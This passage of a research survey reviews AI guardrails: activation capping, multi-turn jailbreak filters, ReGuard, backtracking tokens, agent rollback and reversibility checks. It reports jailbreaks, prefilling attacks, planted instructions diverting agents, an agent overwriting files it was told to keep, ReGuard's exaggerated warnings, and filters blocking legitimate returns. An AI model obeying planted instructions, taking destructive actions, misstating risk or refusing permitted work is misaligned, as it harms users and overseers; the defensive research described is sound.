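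They had each model play 275 roles and averaged its activations over the replies in each role. The assistant axis is the direction from the average role to the model's ordinary assistant replies. Consultants and reviewers tend to lie near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards near the other.

Simulated users then held 100 conversations with each model on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

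The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. This suggests that an ordinary request can bring a drifted model back. In one conversation, a user gave Qwen 3 32B an unethical role, and it answered a series of harmful questions. After several practical questions, its activations returned to their usual range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

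Lu and colleagues also tried holding models in place with a method they call activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a floor:

z ← z + max(τ − z·v, 0) v

Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the model is at 7, the method adds 3 along the axis and changes no other direction. The method was applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. The best value for τ was close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies, so capping probably shifts many ordinary replies too.

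Capping reduced harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new tests. Without capping, the prompts drew harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave a rate of at least a quarter.

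They also replayed a conversation in which Llama had eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Llama suggested talking to other people and later recognised the distress. The user was simulated and their messages stayed the same in the replay, so we don't know how the conversation would have gone if the user had reacted to the new replies.

The formula guarantees a model's position on one axis at the capped layers, but that position only roughly predicts behaviour. It correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Capping also reacts only to the current activations and doesn't forecast anything.

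### Filtering a whole conversation

A user can lead a model towards a harmful reply through a series of messages that each look harmless. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) therefore define the safe set in terms of the conversation so far. They train one network to summarise it as a state, and another, the neural barrier function, to predict whether that state is safe. The aim is to keep the state inside the safe set at every turn. They report a better balance of safety and helpfulness than other guardrails.

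*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) later used this barrier as a baseline for a method that trains a model to weigh an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation before each reply. The paper tested both methods with Llama-3.1-8B on seven sets of adversarial conversations.

| Defence | Average rate of harmful replies | Lowest and highest rate across the sets | Harmless requests answered in full |
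|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 45.0% to 98.3% | 93.0% |
| Neural barrier function | 50.6% | 7.5% to 87.4% | 87.5% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 1.7% to 21.7% | 93.3% |

The barrier cut the rate from 86.7% to 7.5% on one set, but only from 90.8% to 85.8% on another. The learned boundary apparently carries over to only some styles of conversation.

The comparison favours TRACE somewhat, because its training included the same kinds of conversations as five of the seven sets contain. On the other two sets, TRACE still let through 20.0% and 19.2%, compared with 74.2% and 31.7% for the barrier.

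### Filtering by consequences

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure by what happens in the world, so even a polite message counts as a failure if it places an order the user can't afford. For a shopping agent, the margin ℓ(s) could be the user's budget minus the total in the cart, where s is the actual state of the shop.

The agent can't see s directly, so their guardrail, ReGuard, works from a latent state z that encodes its recent observations and actions. The value V(z) is defined as it was for the braking car, with ℓ(s) as the margin, and the latent safe set contains every z with V(z) ≥ 0. This definition treats each latent state as if it matched exactly one state of the world. That assumption fails if the agent's context lists a refund as unpaid after it has gone through, because the same context could also occur when the refund is still unpaid.

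ReGuard is a small language model with one billion parameters. A language model normally scores every possible next token by how well it fits the text. ReGuard is trained so that these scores instead estimate how safe the future will be after each token. If the agent's proposed action has a positive score, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces the action with the highest-scoring one, so the same network serves as both monitor and fallback policy.

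Pandya and colleagues trained these scores in simulators with the discounted safety Bellman equation. The discount applies only when a reply ends, because the world doesn't change while the model is still writing. During training, they considered only tokens that were likely under the original model, which discourages gibberish. The more common method, a penalty for departing from the original model's scores, could shift the zero threshold that separates safe from unsafe.

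When outcomes are uncertain, their equation averages the value over the possible next states. If an action leads to a value of 10 half the time and −5 otherwise, the average is 2.5, so the action can count as safe even though half the runs end in failure. The worst-case calculation used for vehicles would classify it as unsafe.

### Driving from a text description

In the first test, a simulated car moved at constant speed and had to pass two obstacles to reach the far side of the road. At each step, a model read a description of the car's surroundings and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. Each guardrail controlled the car by itself for the whole run.

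| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail given the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard was trained for 66 hours in this simulator, while the two GPT models were only prompted. The result shows how much specialised training helped, but it does not measure how well a current frontier model could drive if given time to reason.

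ReGuard's classification of which states were still safe almost perfectly matched that of the guardrail that knew the car's position, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.99. But its true-negative rate was only 0.56. Of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback policy went on to fail, it rejected 56% and approved the other 44%.

These two results are compatible. A good driver could have saved the car from many of the states that ReGuard approved, but ReGuard's fallback policy couldn't. The corridor agent has the same problem in cell 2, where a step right would save it but its own policy steps left. A filter that hands control to a particular fallback policy needs an accurate estimate of what that policy can do, and ReGuard's estimate was too high.

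### Why a one-step monitor acts too late

Pandya and colleagues next used ReGuard to supervise other language models as they drove. For comparison, they trained a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a collision.

Such a monitor can predict every step correctly and still raise the alarm too late, as the braking car shows. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the car needs 40 m to stop. If it is 45 m from the obstacle, the monitor allows another second at full speed because the car will still be 25 m away. At 25 m, it allows one more second, which brings the car to 5 m. It raises the alarm only then, when the car is 35 m short of the distance it needs to stop.

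A better fallback policy can't fix this. One tested policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove from the start, but it barely improved the success rate when it took over only after the one-step monitor's alarm. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every model it supervised and needed no retraining to switch between them.

The one-step monitor had the fewest failures when it had no fallback policy, because its alarm stopped the simulation, but a real car can't stop instantly. The share of runs that reached the goal was no higher than without a guardrail.

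### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and GPT-4o, given only a prompt, also succeeded with seven. The small model that ReGuard was built from succeeded with five.

Eight carts are too few to show which methods perform better. The task also needs little planning, because removing the five most expensive items always gives the lowest possible total. GPT-4o removed the most expensive items first in the example Pandya and colleagues describe.

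In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the test measured whether ReGuard's advice could persuade the driver to take it. When ReGuard gave advice only if the driver's intended action looked unsafe, the share of runs that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

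ReGuard adapted its wording to the listener. For the driver who wanted urgency, it stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. Its training rewarded the driver's safety but not the accuracy of the advice, so an exaggerated warning that kept the driver safe would have received the same reward as an accurate one.

Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the trained network. Their method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which many tasks lack. Each guardrail covers only the definition of failure it was trained on.

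The driving tests don't show how well ReGuard works in unfamiliar situations either, because the two obstacles stayed in the same places. If someone moved them, or a shop redesigned its website, the learned values could be wrong, as the braking car's dry-road values were on a wet road. UNISafe, the robot filter that treats disagreement between networks as a failure, was designed to catch some such errors, but ReGuard has no similar check.

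## What do backtracking and rollback restore?

No filter stops every bad output or action, so some developers also give models a way to undo those that get through. They can train the model to withdraw text it has just written, or build software that restores the agent's context and files to an earlier state.

### Taking back text

A language model normally can't delete a token it has already written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained two models to emit a special reset token when an answer has started badly. The software hides what the model wrote before the token from the user, and the model begins a new answer. In one example, the model responds to a request for a violent manifesto with "Sure", resets, and then asks the user to explain what they want in a non-violent way.

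The discarded text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second answer. A reset therefore changes what the user sees but does not return the model to its earlier state.

Training had two stages. In the first, the models learned to continue an unsafe opening with the reset token and a safe answer, but not to produce the unsafe opening itself. In the second, they learned from pairs of answers. Resetting after an unsafe opening was marked as better than finishing the unsafe answer, and giving a safe answer straight away as better than resetting and then writing an unsafe one. Only 1,367 pairs concerned safety, and another 12,260 concerned general helpfulness.

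The table gives the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 prompts from four safety tests.

| Model | Both stages, no reset token | Reset token, first stage only | Reset token, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.8% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

The first stage achieved little because the models hardly ever used the token. After the second stage, Gemma reset in 60.6% of its answers to these prompts and Llama in 49.9%. Without the token, Llama gave unsafe answers to only about one prompt in twenty, so many of its resets probably discarded harmless text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these false alarms. On the safety prompts, Llama users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the rate of useful output fell by about 12%. Making the token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept safety at a similar level. On ordinary requests,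 the models almost never reset.

If a model writes pages of good code and then adds one offensive comment, resetting discards the good code too. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to correct only the harmful passage. The model emits a token that opens a correction, repeats the harmful passage exactly, emits a second token and writes a replacement. Each kind of violation has its own tokens, so an operator can turn some corrections off, for example for a medical researcher.

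Another language model generated the 128,000 training examples. The tests used prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. This tests recovery directly because the model starts in a bad state. The tests covered four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and 300 harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers in 61% to 77% of cases after ordinary instruction training, and in 5% to 6.3% with BSAFE.

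Training on BSAFE's data made ordinary answers worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge preferred a standard model to one trained on that data in 71.8% of comparisons. Sel and colleagues instead inserted harmful passages into good answers, so the original text showed how to continue after a correction. The judge preferred the standard model to one trained on this new data in only 50.6% of comparisons. To correct itself, their model gives the number of tokens to delete instead of repeating the passage, which saves about 73 tokens per correction.

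After training on 300,000 of these examples, the models went through reinforcement learning, with a critic model judging their answers.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gave a safe answer without deleting anything | 1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage and continued well | 1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage and continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Gave an unsafe answer without deleting anything | −1 |

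On a set of harmful requests, standard models gave harmful answers 24% to 28% of the time. Training on the examples alone reduced this to between 14% and 17%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 1% or 2%. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Training each model took about 800 GPU hours.

The reward is the same whether a model avoids a harmful passage or writes it and then deletes it. When the experimenters blocked the deletion tokens in one trained model, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the standard model. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from deleting harmful text rather than writing less of it.

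This is good enough for a chatbot if the software holds back the text for a moment before showing it. But an agent's output also contains tool calls, and deleting a call from the text doesn't cancel an order a shop has already received.

### Restoring the context and the files together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built software that restores an agent's files along with its context. It works as follows:

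1. At each call to the model, the software saves the context and a snapshot of the workspace, which is the folder the agent works in.
2. An agent that is stuck can ask for a list of up to 80 restore points, with a summary of what it did after each one.
3. The agent chooses a point and writes a note for its restored self, which might list the ideas it has ruled out and suggest what to try next.
4. The software restarts the agent from that point. It puts back deleted files, removes new ones and reverses edits. It reads the earlier replies and tool results from a log instead of running the steps again.
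5. The software adds the new note and any older ones to the restored context, and the agent continues.

Computer-using agents often fail when they try to restore an earlier state through their own actions. AgentRewind avoids this problem because the agent only has to choose the restore point.

The main test used 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. A program checked the requirements in order and told the agent the first unmet one. The run ended in failure if five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement.

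Zhuang and colleagues compared four strategies for an agent: continuing from where it was, starting over with notes on its failures, continuing under a safety reviewer, and using AgentRewind. The reviewer was a small language model that blocked any action it classified as unsafe. The table gives the average share of tasks completed over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
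| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Safety review nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over restarting was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These tasks probably favour rollback. Every task can be solved without going back, but many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as overwriting a source file. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 74 with AgentRewind, 70 by continuing and 63 by restarting.

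The checking program also gave the agents reliable evidence that something was wrong. An agent that invents figures for a report and never notices would have no reason to return to an earlier state.

Leaving out any part of the method removed most or all of the benefit, as this comparison with GPT-5.4 on the 82 tasks shows:

| Context restored | Files restored | Note carried back | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
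| Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 65.9% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 51.2% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 43.9% |
| Continue without going back | | | 62.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than continuing without going back, probably because the context no longer matched the workspace. Restoring both without a note was also worse than continuing. The models ran at a temperature of zero, so they always chose the most likely next token. An agent returned to the same context without a note would tend to make the same choice again.

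In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed under the first strategy and restarted each twice from its final state. Agents that could only continue completed 4 of the tasks, and agents that could rewind completed 15. Testing only runs in which continuing had already failed exaggerates the difference, but the results show that at least 15 of the agents were stuck in a state from which they could recover with the right tool.

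### Six overwritten files

One of these tasks shows what rollback can save after an agent destroys data. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then use it to build a catalogue. The image collection included six deliberately damaged files, which the library was supposed to reject. The agent was told to leave them unchanged.

The agent that could only continue repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting. The program overwrote the six damaged files with valid images. The agent later made new damaged files, which the library rejected as it should, but their contents did not match the originals. The agent met nine of the ten requirements.

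Restarting brought back the original files every time but threw away the finished repairs. After 26 restarts, the agent had met eight requirements.

The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting. It then returned to just before it ran the catalogue program. This restored the six files and kept the repaired library. Its note included a warning about the destructive setting. On the second attempt, the agent chose the right setting and met all ten requirements.

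Without a copy, an agent could imitate the lost files but could not recover their exact contents. AgentRewind could recover them only because the files were in the workspace. If the program had overwritten files on a remote server, AgentRewind would have had no snapshot of them.

### Which memories are still true?

A note from a failed attempt can mislead an agent if it describes something that the rollback has undone. Suppose a household robot opens a drawer, takes out a key and later gets stuck. The software then returns everything to the moment before the robot opened the drawer. The robot can still use a note that the drawer contains a key, but a note that it is holding the key is now false.

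Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, designed a memory for this problem. It stores the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which the restored context already describes. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback has undone, the agent should treat it as a clue to check again.

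Their method, RIR, also takes the decision to go back partly out of the agent's hands. A reviewer (the same language model with different instructions) examines the run when the agent asks for help or when a set number of steps has passed. That number is

4 + 4 × (1 − urgency)

where the reviewer rates urgency from 0 to 1 at the previous review. An urgency of 0.5 gives six steps until the next review.

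If the reviewer decides to go back, the model looks for the part of the run that probably caused the failure. Within that part, it picks the latest saved state in which the cause is absent, so the agent loses as little good work as possible.

The table gives the success rates of DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 67.9% |
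| Memory without rollback | 70.5% |
| Rollback without memory | 69.4% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Rollback and memory together gained about nine points, while either alone gained less than three. Some of the variation may be chance. Reviews at fixed intervals reached 74.5% when the agent could not request extra reviews but only 69.0% when it could, which is hard to explain otherwise. Across three benchmarks, the full method's average success was 3.0 to 6.6 points higher than the best alternative's, depending on the model.

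The main tests compare this memory with no memory, not with a free-form note like AgentRewind's, so we can't tell how much the agent gains from leaving out stale claims.

Actions outside the restored environment create the opposite problem, because their effects can remain after the context that recorded them is gone. If an agent pays a refund and then returns to a point before the payment, it may pay the refund again unless its note mentions the payment.

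### Walking back to the start of the drift

To choose a restore point, someone has to find out where the run went wrong. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, give this job to a small language model that works separately from the main agent. It starts at a step that an outside detector has flagged and works backwards:

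1. It decides whether the step served the assigned task.
2. If not, it lists the changes the agent made in that step, such as sending an email or editing a record.
3. It looks up the documentation of the services involved and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible.
4. It moves back one step and repeats the process until it has found several consecutive steps that served the task.
5. It either returns the agent to a point before the drift or writes a report for a human.

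The stopping rule relies on drift being continuous once it starts. If an agent left its task, returned to it for several steps and then left again, the search could stop too early and miss the first changes.

Restoring an agent's context is enough if the agent only read things after going wrong and whatever misled it is no longer there. An agent misled by an email will find the same email after the rollback, so it also needs a warning. Restoring the context does not undo anything the agent changed outside it.

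El Hamraoui and colleagues call a change irreversible if the agent cannot restore the previous state with the operations and information it has at that moment. By this definition, overwriting a setting is irreversible if nobody recorded the old value, even though the program would accept that value. Saving a little information beforehand can therefore make a change reversible.

The current system doesn't reverse changes itself. It hands over to a human if the agent changed anything while off course, so the sorting in step 3 is mainly used for the report.

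The tests covered only cases where the agent drifted without changing anything. In 40 tasks with simulated apps, a planted instruction diverted a GPT-4o agent to a different task. The table shows average goal completion. In the second column, the agent would encounter the same instruction again after a rollback.

| Condition | Instruction met once | Instruction still present |
|---|---|---|
| No planted instruction | 35.3% | 42.5% |
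| Planted instruction, no recovery | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery by a trained model with 2 billion parameters | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Recovery by GPT-4o | 32.5% | 45.0% |

The small model restored most of the lost performance, but it restored none without training. With GPT-4o-mini as the main agent, recovery from an instruction that was still present reached only 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without the instruction. This weaker agent often ignored the warning. Since an outside detector supplied the starting point, the results don't show how well the system would work if nobody had noticed the drift.

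### Effects that software can't take back

The survey *Always-On Agents*, by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), divides rollback into three kinds.

| Kind | What it reverses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Something the agent has stored | Restoring a fact that the agent had replaced with a wrong one |
| Workflow | A task that stopped partway | Cancelling the hotel after the flight booking failed |
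| External | An effect already made on the outside world | Getting back a payment |

Workspace files don't fit neatly into this scheme. They are outside the agent's memory, but the software fully controls them and can restore them as easily as it restores the memory. It doesn't have that control over a bank or another person's inbox.

Ding and colleagues examined 435 works, of which only 27 offered any kind of rollback. They believe external rollback is both the rarest kind and the most important.

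Workflow rollback usually relies on compensating actions, which make up for an earlier step without erasing it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that plans a compensating action for each step in advance and carries them out in reverse order if the task fails. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

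The traveller may still lose a cancellation fee, and both companies keep a record of the booking. Compensation therefore leads to an acceptable state, not the original one. It also works only if a suitable action exists. An agent that mistakenly sends a confidential email can apologise, but the recipient has still read it.

Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may word its request slightly differently after a rollback, so that an outside service treats it as new. The agent can then make a payment twice or reuse a permission it had already used up. They recommend recording irreversible effects and reusing the recorded result instead of resending the request.

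AgentRewind does this for steps before the restore point by reading their results from the log. Steps after the restore point are riskier, because only the agent's note can preserve a record of their outside effects.

### Asking before an irreversible action

If nobody can undo an action, the last chance to prevent harm is before the agent takes it. Kang and colleagues built a filter, POLAR, that looks for a way back before it allows a tool call. A human expert first writes down how the effects of each tool can be reversed, and POLAR scores each reversing step from 0 to 1:

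- An exact reversal gets the expert's confidence in it, w. Some reversals count only under a stated condition.
- A compensating action gets w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- An action with no reversal gets 0.

POLAR scores a sequence by its lowest-scoring step and blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. With w = 0.95, a compensating action with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, but one with a loss of 0.2 scores 0.76 and is blocked.

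Leave No Trace, the robot-training method, made a similar check by learning to estimate whether its reset policy could return. POLAR doesn't test whether the reversal would work and relies instead on the expert's list, which is easier to inspect but may contain mistakes.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weakest models and fell for the two strongest. On the shop tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for.

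Even the gains with the airline may have little to do with reversibility, since a weak agent may do better when it makes fewer changes. Kang and colleagues also tried a version that accepted only exact reversals. The airline's list contained none, so this version blocked almost every change. It still improved one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

POLAR can also ask the user for confirmation instead of blocking the action, but Kang and colleagues have no verified results for this version. In principle, it suits these tasks better, because an agent that must always stay inside the recoverable set can never buy a non-refundable ticket, even if the customer wants one. With confirmation, the agent acts freely while it can still recover, and the user decides whether it may take a step it can't undo.

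Rollback software lets an agent ask fewer questions because it enlarges the set of states from which the agent can recover. An agent with snapshots of its workspace can delete a file there without asking, but it should still ask before making a payment, which the snapshots can't undo.

The same action can be reversible in one state and irreversible in another, so it isn't always obvious which actions an agent should ask a person about. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover coworkers' work from deleted branches. The old versions containing that work still exist, but no branch points to them. Removing the passwords ends with a clean-up that permanently deletes all such versions. If the agent first puts the work back on a branch, the clean-up won't delete it. A person asked only to approve a clean-up couldn't tell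 whether the work would be lost, so the question also has to state what the clean-up would delete.
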